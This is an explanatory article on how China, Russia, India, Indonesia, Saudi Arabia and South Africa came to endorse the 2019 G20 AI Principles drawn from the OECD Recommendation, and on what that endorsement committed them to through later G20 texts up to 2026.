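# The 2019 endorsement of the G20 AI Principles by China, Russia and other states outside the OECD

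## How OECD principles reached states outside the OECD

The G20 AI Principles are non-binding guidelines for the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers from the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of major economies, agreed to them in Tsukuba, Japan, on 9 June 2019, and the G20's leaders welcomed them in Osaka at the end of that month. The ministers took the text from a Recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income democracies, had adopted on 22 May. Eight G20 countries did not belong to the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Argentina and Brazil had already signed up to the OECD text in May. The other six first agreed to the principles at the G20.

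### The two organisations

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris that produces economic and social analysis, statistics and policy standards, including privacy guidelines that date from 1980. It had 36 members in May 2019 and now has 38, since Colombia and Costa Rica have joined. In November 2019 Audrey Plonk, who headed its digital economy policy division, described all the members as "market economies and democracies". She was speaking in Berlin at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference, and her remark appears in the live captions of the session, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (IGF, 2019).

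A Council of the member states governs the OECD and normally acts by mutual agreement. Its Decisions bind every member except those that abstain. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but it represents "a political commitment to the principles" it contains, according to the explanatory material printed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD expects the states that join a Recommendation to do their best to carry it out.

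The G20 is a looser body than the OECD. In 2019 its members were 19 countries and the European Union, according to the Japan Journal; the African Union joined later. Each year one country holds the presidency, steers the agenda and hosts the summit, and in 2019 that country was Japan. The leaders' personal envoys, called sherpas, oversee negotiations during the year, and ministers hold their own meetings. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, according to *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation. It cannot compel a member to do anything. Because it works by consensus, a single determined government can keep a sentence out of a G20 text, and much depends on how well the presidency prepares the negotiations.

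The G20 had already endorsed the OECD's Principles of Corporate Governance, which had become a benchmark for policy makers and investors. When the OECD (2019) announced its AI principles, it cited the corporate governance principles as an example of what a non-binding text could achieve.

Eleven of the G20's 19 countries were OECD members in 2019: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union is not a member but takes part in the OECD's work, and the European Commission backed the AI principles from the start.

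### The OECD Recommendation

Japan contributed to the OECD text well before it took the text to the G20. In April 2016 it hosted a meeting of information and communications ministers from the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, and proposed eight draft principles for AI research and development. Makiko Yamada, the vice-minister who had been in charge of that discussion, recalled them at the Berlin session of the IGF: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Karine Perset, an OECD official, said there that Japan then encouraged the OECD to study AI and organise events on it, and that these events led to broad agreement that governments needed some high-level principles.

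The drafting took about a year. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group, according to the OECD's background note to the Recommendation. The group had more than 50 members from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted it on 22 May. Perset said about 20 governments had members in the expert group, and acknowledged that regions such as Africa had not been closely involved.

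The first part of the Recommendation contains five principles. They apply to all stakeholders, but most of the duties fall on "AI actors", a term that covers anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is an AI actor just as much as the company that built it. The G20 (2019) reproduced the principles in an annex to the ministers' statement, and in that wording they come to this:

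- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: people should develop and use AI for ends that benefit humanity and the planet, such as reducing inequality and protecting the natural environment.
- Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and should build in safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it affects should be able to understand its results and to challenge a harmful one.
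- Robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety risks.
- Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles, each according to its role.

The second part contains five recommendations to governments. First, they should consider long-term public investment in AI research and open datasets, and encourage private investment in both. Second, they should foster a "digital ecosystem" for AI, meaning the infrastructure and the arrangements for sharing data and know-how that developers need. Third, they should review their regulations and consider controlled experiments in which developers can test systems before wider use. Fourth, they should prepare workers for change through training and support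 for people who lose their jobs. Fifth, they should co-operate internationally, including on common technical standards and comparable measurements of AI development. The last recommendation lists the OECD first among the forums where governments should work together, which was potentially awkward for a G20 text because eight G20 countries were not OECD members.

The OECD has since changed its own version, revising the definition of an AI system in 2023 and rewording several principles in 2024, partly to deal with generative AI. The heading of the second principle now refers to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The G20 annex of June 2019 keeps the original wording, so the current OECD text is not exactly what China or India agreed to.

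### Adherence and the six newcomers

A state can join an OECD Recommendation without belonging to the OECD. The AI Recommendation is addressed to "Adherents", meaning OECD members and any non-members that have formally signed up. Adherents are to promote and implement the five principles, and to put the five recommendations into effect in national policies and international co-operation. The Council also invited non-Adherents to take account of the text and adhere to it. Adherence creates no legal duty, but it records a government's support for a specific text, and the OECD's digital policy committee reports to the Council on how Adherents are implementing it. Andrew Wyckoff, then the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, described the effect as a political commitment "with moral suasion" in an interview with the news service Science|Business (*Step by step, world leaders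 strive to find consensus on AI development*, 2019).

The Recommendation had 42 adherents on the day it was adopted. The OECD named them as its 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures on the digital economy, lists each of the 42.

China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa first accepted the OECD principles by endorsing the G20 text. Doing so did not make them adherents to the OECD Recommendation, although Saudi Arabia adhered later. Accounts of the endorsement often mistakenly count Brazil among these newcomers. Brazil and Argentina had both adhered to the Recommendation more than two weeks before the ministers met in Tsukuba. The G20 text added little for these two, since they had already accepted the same principles in a stronger form.

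### From Paris to Tsukuba and Osaka

On the day the OECD adopted the Recommendation, Japan said that it wanted to deepen the discussion of AI in the G20 on the basis of that text. Vice-Minister Watanabe, representing Japan, made the statement at the signing ceremony in Paris, according to *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted* (Permanent Delegation of Japan to the OECD, 2019).

Agreement was not certain when trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 June. The Japan Times reported that attention was on whether they could agree on the OECD's principles, which China and Russia had not signed. The newspaper also reported that AI was on the agenda of G20 talks for the first time. The United States and China were in an open trade dispute, and the same meeting had to deal with reform of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

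The digital economy ministers discussed AI on the afternoon of 8 June, the first day of the two-day meeting, and agreed on the principles that day, according to a news report reproduced by CAIDP. In their formal statement on 9 June, the ministers committed themselves to "a human-centered approach to AI", guided by principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI", and attached the text as an annex (G20, 2019). They supported the five principles but only took note of the five recommendations to governments. Every G20 member attended, as did nine guest countries, including Egypt on behalf of the African Union. In *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed the agreement first among the meeting's results on the digital economy and described it as the G20's first on AI principles.

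The G20 leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. In paragraph 12 of their declaration, they repeated the commitment to a human-centred approach and welcomed the "non-binding G20 AI Principles" (G20, 2019). The passage takes up two sentences of a paragraph that also covers intellectual property, digital security and smart cities. Science|Business found the text bland, but thought it unusual for leaders from Vladimir Putin to Donald Trump to approve the same words about a new technology.

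### How Japan obtained agreement

There is little evidence about the negotiations, and most of it comes from one news report and one Japanese official. Participants told Science|Business that Japan had acted as a broker, and that the United States and China, an unlikely pair, had both argued for economic growth and national autonomy, while the European Union and Canada had pressed for international co-ordination to protect privacy and social solidarity. Senior Japanese officials travelled widely before the summit to gather support. Governments regarded the OECD as a relatively neutral place for experts to discuss new technologies, which helped.

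The same report describes one concession to members outside the OECD, including China and Russia, which did not want to appear to endorse a statement from a club they did not belong to. An earlier draft said that the G20 principles were "based on" the OECD's work, and the negotiators changed this to "drawn from". The change affected only how the OECD's work was credited. At the Berlin session of the IGF, a colleague from the OECD called the two sets of principles similar, and Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who led the G20 discussions on AI, corrected him or her, saying they were identical. If Iida is right, any doubts China and Russia had about the substance did not alter the five principles.

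Japan's government had also settled on its own "human-centred" social principles for AI in March 2019 and proposed them to the G20, according to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a review of AI rule-making from the Japanese institute JIPDEC. The final statement takes its principles from the OECD and the language around them from Japan, including the phrase "human-centered future society" and a reference to Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for that vision. The ministers also credited China's 2016 presidency with starting the G20's discussion of the digital economy and promised special attention to developing countries. Such passages probably made the package easier to accept for governments that had no part in the OECD's work, though no negotiator has said so on record.

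The six newcomers did not automatically consent to Japan's proposals in 2019. Three of them publicly resisted its main digital initiative, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's plan for the G20 to back the free movement of data across borders, under the label "data free flow with trust". The Japan Times (2019) reported from Osaka that India, South Africa and China were sceptical of the plan or opposed it outright because they had their own systems of data governance. The G20 settled for language that left room for domestic law. There are no reports of a similar fight over AI. The most likely explanation is that the AI text did not threaten any of the newcomers' existing laws or policies, but officials may also have dealt with objections before the ministers arrived.

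Most of what the six governments said about the principles at the time is unknown. A month later, Iida (2019) summarised the ministers' discussion in a set of slides, *Ｇ２０茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合および大阪サミットの結果について*. Without naming any country, Iida reported that many spoke of AI's promise, several described how they were using it, and developing countries voiced concern about its effects on jobs and inequality. The ministers' joint statement does not attribute views to individual governments either, so the public record of the meeting does not show the positions of India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. According to Science|Business, the Saudi government, which was due to chair the G20 next, planned to continue the work on AI with a focus on employment. This fits the concern about jobs but does not explain why it agreed to the principles.

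There is slightly more evidence about China, all of it from after the endorsement. Iida told the Berlin audience that he had found it "very impressive for me, personally" to reach agreement with the Chinese government too, but he did not explain how it came about. A Chinese participant in the same IGF session said that her country was open to international co-operation, and that its government had issued principles for responsible AI that year with similar concepts, such as trustworthy and human-centric AI. She added that China particularly stressed development and using AI to reduce poverty, but she did not mention the G20 text.

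## What the endorsement committed these states to

China, Russia and the other states that endorsed the G20 text made a political commitment and took on no legal duties. They did not agree to report on their progress, and no body is responsible for checking it. The commitment's main practical use is that critics at home and abroad can quote it.

### The wording of June 2019

Neither the ministers' statement nor the leaders' declaration uses the word "endorse" in its passages on AI. In the same sentence, the ministers commit themselves to a human-centred approach and describe the principles as non-binding. They say the annex also offers "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

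In the annex's opening sentence, the G20 "supports" the five principles in Section 1 but only "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, the half of the annex that sets out what governments should do. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a text means acknowledging it without approving it. A government could therefore ignore the recommendations on research funding, regulation or retraining without going back on what it endorsed.

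The leaders were a little cooler than their ministers, since their Osaka declaration only welcomed the AI principles. The same declaration endorsed a set of principles on infrastructure investment, which it called "our common strategic direction and high aspiration", and another on protecting whistleblowers. The ranking of such verbs is a matter of convention, and one word is thin evidence of anyone's intentions, but the drafters did choose a weaker verb for the AI principles than for the other two sets.

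The 2019 AI passages record no reservation by any state, and the ministers and leaders wrote "we" throughout their commitments. Other G20 passages do show disagreement. The trade half of the ministers' statement attributes a call for stronger rules on industrial subsidies to "many members", which implies that others did not join it. The *G-20 Bali Leaders' Declaration* (2022) recorded that most members condemned the war in Ukraine and that there were "other views".

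Governments could also stay out of a text. On 28 June 2019, leaders in Osaka issued a separate declaration on the digital economy. China joined despite its doubts about Japan's plan for data. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019) lists 24 participants, but not India, Indonesia or South Africa. Those three newcomers, out of six, were willing to withhold their names that week, but they did not block the AI text.

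### The annex and the OECD Recommendation compared

The principles and recommendations in the annex match the OECD's wording of May 2019 except in spelling and punctuation, which supports Iida's remark that the two sets are identical. The G20 left out most of the surrounding OECD text.

| | OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | G20 annex, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Five, including "AI system" and "AI actors" | None |
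| What states do with the five principles | Adherents should "promote and implement" them | The G20 "supports" them |
| What states do with the five recommendations | Adherents should implement them | The G20 "takes note of" them |
| Whose conduct the principles cover | Mostly that of AI actors | Mostly that of AI actors |
| Reporting | A committee monitors implementation and reports within five years, then regularly | None |
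| Preamble | Cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other texts | None |

The most important difference between the OECD text and the G20 annex is the OECD's phrase "promote and implement". According to a note printed with the OECD's 2019 text, Recommendations have "great moral force", and members that do not intend to implement one usually abstain when the Council adopts it. Joining a Recommendation is therefore some evidence that a government intends to implement it. Agreeing to the G20 annex is weaker evidence, since a government could support the principles without planning to implement them.

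Most of the duties in Section 1 fall on AI actors, so a state that supports the accountability principle agrees that companies and agencies should answer for their systems, but does not promise to pass a law requiring them to. The principles apply to the state itself mainly when one of its agencies deploys or operates an AI system.

The annex contains none of the OECD's later revisions. The definition of an AI system that the OECD adopted in November 2023 covers systems that generate content and allows for objectives that are implicit. In May 2024 the OECD made these additions, among others:

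- AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression.
- Safeguards should cover intentional misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose.
- People should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.
- Governments should work together so that their rules for AI are compatible.

Some of the 2024 changes loosened the text. Under the 2019 wording, AI actors should give people adversely affected by a decision plain information on the factors and logic behind it. The revised text adds the qualifier "where feasible and useful". The OECD also made its own reports less frequent. The next is due within five years of the revision, and after that the committee must report at least every ten years.

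The G20 does not appear to have updated its annex. The OECD's current background note mentions only the 2019 G20 text, and G20 ministers referred to that version when they returned to the principles in later years. An endorsing state that is not an Adherent has therefore never agreed to the provisions on disinformation or on shutting systems down.

### A hypothetical case: live face recognition

Suppose police in one of the endorsing states install live face recognition at a railway station. Cameras film everyone who passes, software compares each face with a watchlist, and officers stop the people it matches. They stop a woman whom the software has mistaken for a suspect, and she and a civil liberties group turn to the G20 AI Principles.

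The police are AI actors under the OECD's definition because they operate the system. The G20 annex uses the term without defining it, so the government has some room to argue that the principles concern only developers. That argument is weak because the annex, according to a footnote, draws on the OECD's text.

Clause 1.2 is the critics' strongest support. Under its first paragraph, AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including freedom, privacy and non-discrimination, at every stage of a system's life. The paragraph has no exception for policing or national security and does not contain the phrase "appropriate to the context". The group could argue that scanning every traveller violates privacy, and that the system discriminates if the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. But the clause does not rule out any particular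 technology or provide a test for weighing privacy against public safety. The government would probably answer that a national law authorises the cameras, and that the rule of law requires no more.

The qualifiers begin in the second paragraph of clause 1.2, which says AI actors should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human determination", but only ones that are "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. If an officer looks at each match from a surveillance system before stopping anyone, the government can claim that a human made the decision. Critics may object that a two-second glance at a screen is not a human decision, and the annex sets no standard for settling the disagreement.

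Under clause 1.3, on transparency, people should know when they are interacting with an AI system, and those it harms should receive enough plain information to challenge the result. The station therefore needs signs, and the woman should be told why the software picked her out. However, all of this information need only be "appropriate to the context". The government can argue that very little is appropriate in police work, because details of the watchlist would help suspects avoid the cameras.

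The critics might also demand a review of the surveillance laws by citing clause 2.3, under which governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate" their regulations. The clause would give them little support, because the G20 only took note of it and the stated aim of the review is to encourage innovation and competition in trustworthy AI. The clause also recommends controlled experiments, so the government could present the station as a trial, although a public concourse is hard to describe as a controlled environment.

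Even if the critics win every one of these arguments, they cannot start a formal complaint under the annex, which names no body to hear one, sets no deadline and provides for no penalty. Any remedy for the woman would have to come from the laws and courts of her own country. If her government had also adhered to the OECD Recommendation, the OECD's committee would include the country in its monitoring, but this would help her only slightly because the Recommendation has no procedure for individual complaints either. The critics can still quote the principles in parliament, in the press or in court as a text that their own government accepted.

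### Later G20 texts, 2020 to 2025

The G20's digital economy ministers made the group's firmest statement on the principles on 22 July 2020, a year after Tsukuba and under the Saudi presidency. They declared that they "support the G20 AI Principles" and expressly included both sections, which closed, at least on paper, the gap the annex had left. They also wrote, "We each commit to advance the G20 AI Principles, in accordance with national priorities" (G20, 2020). The word "each" made the commitment individual, and "in accordance with national priorities" let every government decide how much the commitment required.

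As a first step, the ministers published examples of national policies that advance the principles, which the Saudi presidency had collected with the OECD's help. Governments chose their own examples and could include any policy that was meant to advance the principles or had that effect. The ministers described the list as "not meant to be prescriptive" and said that G20 countries did not necessarily endorse the policies on it. They also acknowledged that few of the policies had existed long enough to be evaluated. This is the nearest the G20 came to the OECD's reporting on implementation, but the list mainly presented governments' policies rather than checking whether they had followed the principles.

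In the G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020) that November, the leaders promised to keep promoting discussions about a human-centred approach and took note of the examples, but they did not repeat their ministers' commitment. The declaration's paragraph on corruption is far more demanding. In it, the leaders promised "concrete efforts by 2021" towards making foreign bribery a crime, "with a view to possible adherence by all G20 countries" to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. The G20 can therefore set a date and steer its members towards an OECD instrument, but the passage on AI sets no date and does not mention adhering to the OECD Recommendation.

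The G20's digital ministers met in Trieste in August 2021, under the Italian presidency. They reaffirmed their "willingness to implement trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" and committed to "further advancing the implementation" of the principles (G20, 2021). They set no targets, and most of what they wrote about AI was about helping small firms and start-ups adopt it.

AI also became a regular subject for the leaders. CAIDP lists an AI provision at paragraph 61 of their 2023 New Delhi declaration. In Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, they called for a pro-innovation approach to regulation that upholds human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration*. Much of this vocabulary comes from the 2019 principles. The leaders also wanted to use the United Nations and other forums to bring in developing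 countries' views.

South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025, and its ministerial meeting in Cape Town on 29 September ended with a chair's statement, which presidencies usually issue when members have not agreed on a joint text. Because such a statement gives the chair's account of the meeting, it is weaker evidence than a joint declaration of what any one government accepted. The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025) mostly uses "the meeting reaffirmed" where a joint declaration would use "we". The published version still contains a stray note from the European Union about mismatched annexes, which suggests that members had at least worked on a draft.

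According to the chair, the meeting reaffirmed the 2019 principles and supported approaches to AI that are "consistent with human rights". The chair said the principles highlight the importance of international co-operation, which is covered in Section 2, the half that ministers had only noted in 2019. The statement also mentions respect for "sovereignty in the digital environment" several times, often next to human rights. Two months later, on 22 November, leaders at the South African summit also reaffirmed the principles in their declaration and recalled the commitments made in New Delhi and Rio, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*.

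### Chapel Hill, 2026

The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and held a ministerial meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. In their statement of 2 September, the G20 (2026) ministers wrote that they "acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". They did not withdraw the principles, but "acknowledge" is the weakest verb ministers had applied to them since 2019. The sentence appears in a passage about using AI in public services, and the ministers did not build on it elsewhere in the statement.

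The ministers concentrated on a new text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). It contains 24 aims in three groups, covering research, commercialisation and wide adoption. Each group begins with "We aim to", and the ministers asked governments to apply the principles "in a flexible manner". Under the principles, governments should fund basic research, let firms test products under relaxed rules and use public purchasing to create early markets. They should rely on existing regulation where they can and make new rules only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. When considering a regulation, they should also consider what could be lost by adopting a technology late or not at all.

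These aims are much closer to Section 2 of the 2019 annex than to Section 1. Clause 2.3 already recommended controlled testing and a review of regulations, and in 2026 the ministers "support" longer and more detailed versions of both. None of the 24 aims replaces clause 1.3 by giving people affected by an AI system, such as the woman at the railway station, an explanation or a means of challenging the result. Her government could, however, quote several of the aims in favour of the cameras.

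The language of rights also changed. In 2019 the G20 supported a principle that names human rights and democratic values and gives examples, from privacy to labour rights. Neither phrase appears in the two Chapel Hill texts. Each refers once to "fundamental freedoms", which diplomats usually pair with human rights, as the Cape Town chair did in 2025. In the Carolina Principles the phrase is "members' commitments to fundamental freedoms", which seems to add nothing to what each state has already accepted elsewhere. In both texts the ministers then call on members to develop their own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. The 2020 ministers had deferred to national priorities while promising to advance a common set of principles, whereas the 2026 ministers asked for national control in its own right.

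It is unclear which states agreed to the 2026 texts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presents the outcome as a consensus, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it "a historic moment of unity". But the ministers issued both texts as "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", and neither lists them. In 2019, by contrast, the ministers recorded that all G20 members had attended. The 2026 wording leaves open whether all eight of the states outside the OECD, South Africa in particular, took part.

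The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. As of 5 December there was no leaders' text, so they could again "reaffirm" the 2019 principles, "acknowledge" them as their ministers did, or leave them out.

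## Why the wider membership was thought to matter

The G20 endorsement was thought to matter because it gave more governments a common wording to start from when they wrote national policies or negotiated again. The countries that adopted the OECD principles in May 2019 did not include China and were home to less than half of the world's people. In June, China, Russia and other G20 members outside the OECD accepted the same principles.

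Few commentators wrote about the endorsement in 2019. Several made parts of this case, but none made all of it. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019), a survey of AI ethics around the world, covers the endorsement in two sentences, noting that China and Russia belonged to the G20 but not to the OECD. Matthew Goodman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, did not mention the AI principles in his review of the summit, *Parsing the Osaka G20 Communiqué*. The fullest report from the time, by Science|Business, is mostly about how far governments disagreed on what should come next.

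### How much of the world the OECD text left out

The G20 represents two-thirds of the world's population and 85% of world GDP, according to *The G20 and Global AI Governance* (Radu, 2024). These totals exaggerate what the endorsement added, because they include the United States, Japan and other countries that had already joined the OECD text. The population and GDP of the six newcomers are a better measure. The figures below are rounded and for 2019, with GDP at market exchange rates.

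| | Population (millions) | GDP (US$ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,410 | 14.3 |
| India | 1,380 | 2.8 |
| Indonesia | 270 | 1.1 |
| Russia | 144 | 1.7 |
| South Africa | 58 | 0.4 |
| Saudi Arabia | 35 | 0.8 |
| Six newcomers | about 3,300 | about 21 |
| Share of world total | about 43% | about 24% |

The 42 original adherents had a little over a fifth of the world's people but nearly two-thirds of its economic output. The endorsement therefore roughly tripled the population whose governments had accepted the principles, but increased the combined output of those countries by a much smaller proportion. China and India accounted for more than four-fifths of the added population, and China alone for about two-thirds of the added output.

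The claim that the OECD text lacked major AI powers depends almost entirely on China. In 2019, Science|Business counted five such powers: the United States, China, the European Union, Canada and Japan. All but China had backed the OECD principles from the start. But China was a large omission. It held about 70% of the world's AI patents, against 14% for the United States, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). Patents are a loose measure of ability, but China would be a major power by any plausible measure.

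Even after June 2019, governments representing more than a third of the world's people, including nearly all African governments, had accepted neither text. Okolo and Raji complain that the OECD principles and similar frameworks are spreading without most of the "Global Majority", their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. They also object to inviting governments to sign agreements that others have already drafted. This objection fits the G20 endorsement well, although their chapter is not about it. The OECD had already settled the five principles when ministers met in Tsukuba, and the newcomers could influence only the words around them.

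### The same words with different meanings

The OECD text's first supporters presented it as a statement by democracies. Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, told the OECD that "likeminded democracies" were committing to principles that reflected their shared values, according to Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*. MIT Technology Review remarked in *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI* that the principles seemed to contrast with China's use of AI, especially for face recognition and the surveillance of ethnic groups.

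China accepted the same principles less than three weeks later. Chinese policy is unlikely to have changed in that time. More likely, the text was loose enough for a government to accept it without giving up the practices the magazine had described.

China and Russia already used the text's political vocabulary in their own way. Article 1 of Russia's constitution calls the country a democratic state governed by law. China's constitution promises a "socialist state under the rule of law", but it also describes the political system as a "people's democratic dictatorship" and makes Communist Party leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism. Since 2015 the party has called its development policy "people-centred", which is close to the G20's "human-centred". In a joint statement of February 2022, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin called democracy a universal human value, but added that no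 single model suits every country and that only a country's own people can decide whether it is democratic. Governments that hold this view can support "democratic values" in a G20 text without accepting anyone else's judgement of their elections or courts.

Chinese guidance on AI from the same month shows a similar mixture. On 18 June 2019 an expert group for China's science ministry published recommendations on AI ethics, which Science|Business described as urging developers to observe traditional values such as "harmony and friendliness". Choung, David and Seberger (2023), in *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, compared a separate Chinese document, the Beijing AI Principles, with the European Commission's ethics guidelines. They found similar values in both but expected the two political systems to put them into practice differently. They argued that the European guidelines start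 from individual rights and may not carry over to societies that rank those rights below the rights of the party and the state. This is a prediction, since they did not study how either side applied its principles.

Participants in the OECD's own meetings also disagreed about what the principles meant, according to Science|Business. Some thought that holding AI organisations "accountable" could cover companies that sell software full of bugs. Others replied that the drafters would have written "liable" if they had wanted to make it easier to sue Google or Huawei. Digital Policy Alert, which has compared AI rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, China and other jurisdictions, considers such vagueness necessary for agreement, writing that international alignment on AI rules "demands abstraction".

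The problem is probably worse for the second principle, on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, than for some others, because it depends heavily on a country's political system. Officials in Beijing, Moscow and Paris could more easily agree on whether a medical system works reliably, or whether a company has told customers that they are talking to a machine. The endorsement is therefore better evidence of common ground on safety and disclosure than on rights, where the newcomers' assent seemed most surprising.

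### Whether agreement cost anything

A sceptic could say that the six governments agreed because the text required nothing of them. Goodman, of CSIS, made a similar complaint about the Osaka communiqué as a whole, which he said contained vague commitments and no clear plans for carrying them out. If any government would have signed, we learn little from the fact that China and Russia did.

The usual reply is that India, Indonesia and South Africa, which endorsed the AI Principles, refused to sign another digital text that week, the Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy. Prime Minister Abe issued it on 28 June, at an event lasting about ten minutes, to launch the "Osaka Track", a political push for international rules on data flows and electronic commerce. The declaration supported talks that 78 WTO members had announced in Davos in January, and called for substantial progress by June 2020.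 The leaders of China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Argentina and Brazil joined it.

These three refused for several reasons. *South countries reject "Osaka Track" legitimising e-com pluri-talks* (Kanth, 2019), reported from Geneva, says they wanted the WTO to negotiate on electronic commerce under its 1998 work programme, in which all members take part and decide by consensus. Talks among a self-selected group would undermine that rule. Developing countries also feared losing the freedom to build up their own digital industries, since Japan and its partners wanted to restrict "data localisation" laws, which require companies to keep data inside a country. Kanth relied on unnamed participants and wrote for a service critical of such trade talks, but other accounts broadly agree. Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy* adds that India had its own localisation rules to protect,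 and *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns* (Anya, 2019) attributes Indonesia's decision to worries about data protection.

The refusals show that India, Indonesia and South Africa did not sign everything Japan proposed, but not that agreeing to the AI principles required them to give anything up. The Osaka Track was meant to lead to trade rules that could have forced them to change their laws, whereas the AI principles led to no such rules. The sceptic would therefore expect these governments to refuse the Osaka Track and still accept the principles.

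The comparison doesn't help with China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, because they joined both texts. China's case even supports the sceptic, since it shows that China could sign a digital text that week while acting contrary to it at home. Xi Jinping spoke in favour of the Osaka Track at the launch, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G20 Osaka Summit*, although his government restricted cross-border data flows, cloud computing and online speech. CSIS pointed out the mismatch.

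There is some evidence that China paid attention to wording. Kanth reported that concerns from China, India and South Africa led to the reference to domestic law in the leaders' passage on data. China and Russia also had "based on" changed to "drawn from" in the AI text. Their agreement seems to have been deliberate, but it required little of them.

Palit (2019), an economist at the National University of Singapore, argued that India was giving up the chance to shape digital trade rules in its own favour by keeping its distance from the Osaka Track. The same reasoning gave governments a motive to join the AI principles whether or not they liked them, since members who accept a text are better placed to influence later work based on it.

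### Shared words as a reference point

Supporters of the OECD principles were the first to express the hope that a common text would influence later policy. In The Hill's *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, written before the G20 met, Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, called the principles a "global reference point". She wrote that they were open to any nation that shared democratic values, and that agreement among 42 countries answered talk of an "AI cold war". In July an industry blog, Disruptive Competition Project, extended the idea to the G20. According to its post *OECD Endorses Governing Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, the G20's endorsement introduced countries across the globe to the ideas behind the principles.

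Newman also argued that if a few of the most powerful OECD countries wrote the principles into national policy, those countries might have enough influence over multinational companies to set a global standard. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not require endorsement by China, Russia or any other newcomer. The wider membership would matter more for companies that do most of their business in the newcomers' markets, and for governments looking for a text that was not purely Western.

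The principles became a reference point inside the G20. Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at the University of Cambridge, describes a series of presidencies that each built on the last. In its account, a general commitment to co-operation began under China's presidency in 2016, and Japan's presidency turned it into a set of principles, so the G20's work on AI did not come solely from the OECD. In Rome in 2021 the leaders promised to "advance the implementation" of the principles, which allowed outside researchers to grade each member on that promise, as the G20 Research Group did in its *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022).

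Others doubted that the reference point had any practical effect. The Elcano Royal Institute (2020), a Spanish think tank, acknowledged the endorsement in a paper for the G20's network of research institutes, but found "little progress" on governance since. In her foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, counted more than 180 sets of AI ethics principles, most of them repetitive. The organisations she spoke to had written policies around such principles and did not know what to do next. With so many sets of principles available, it is hard to attribute any particular policy to the G20's version.

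Radu reads the G20's commitment as a sign of broad consensus on ethical AI, but also as an example of the limits of non-binding agreements. She compares it with UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. All 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted the Recommendation in 2021, but by mid-2024 fewer than a quarter of them had put its proposed policy tools into practice.

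### The OECD's two precedents

When the OECD announced the AI principles, it cited its Principles of Corporate Governance and also its 1980 Privacy Guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

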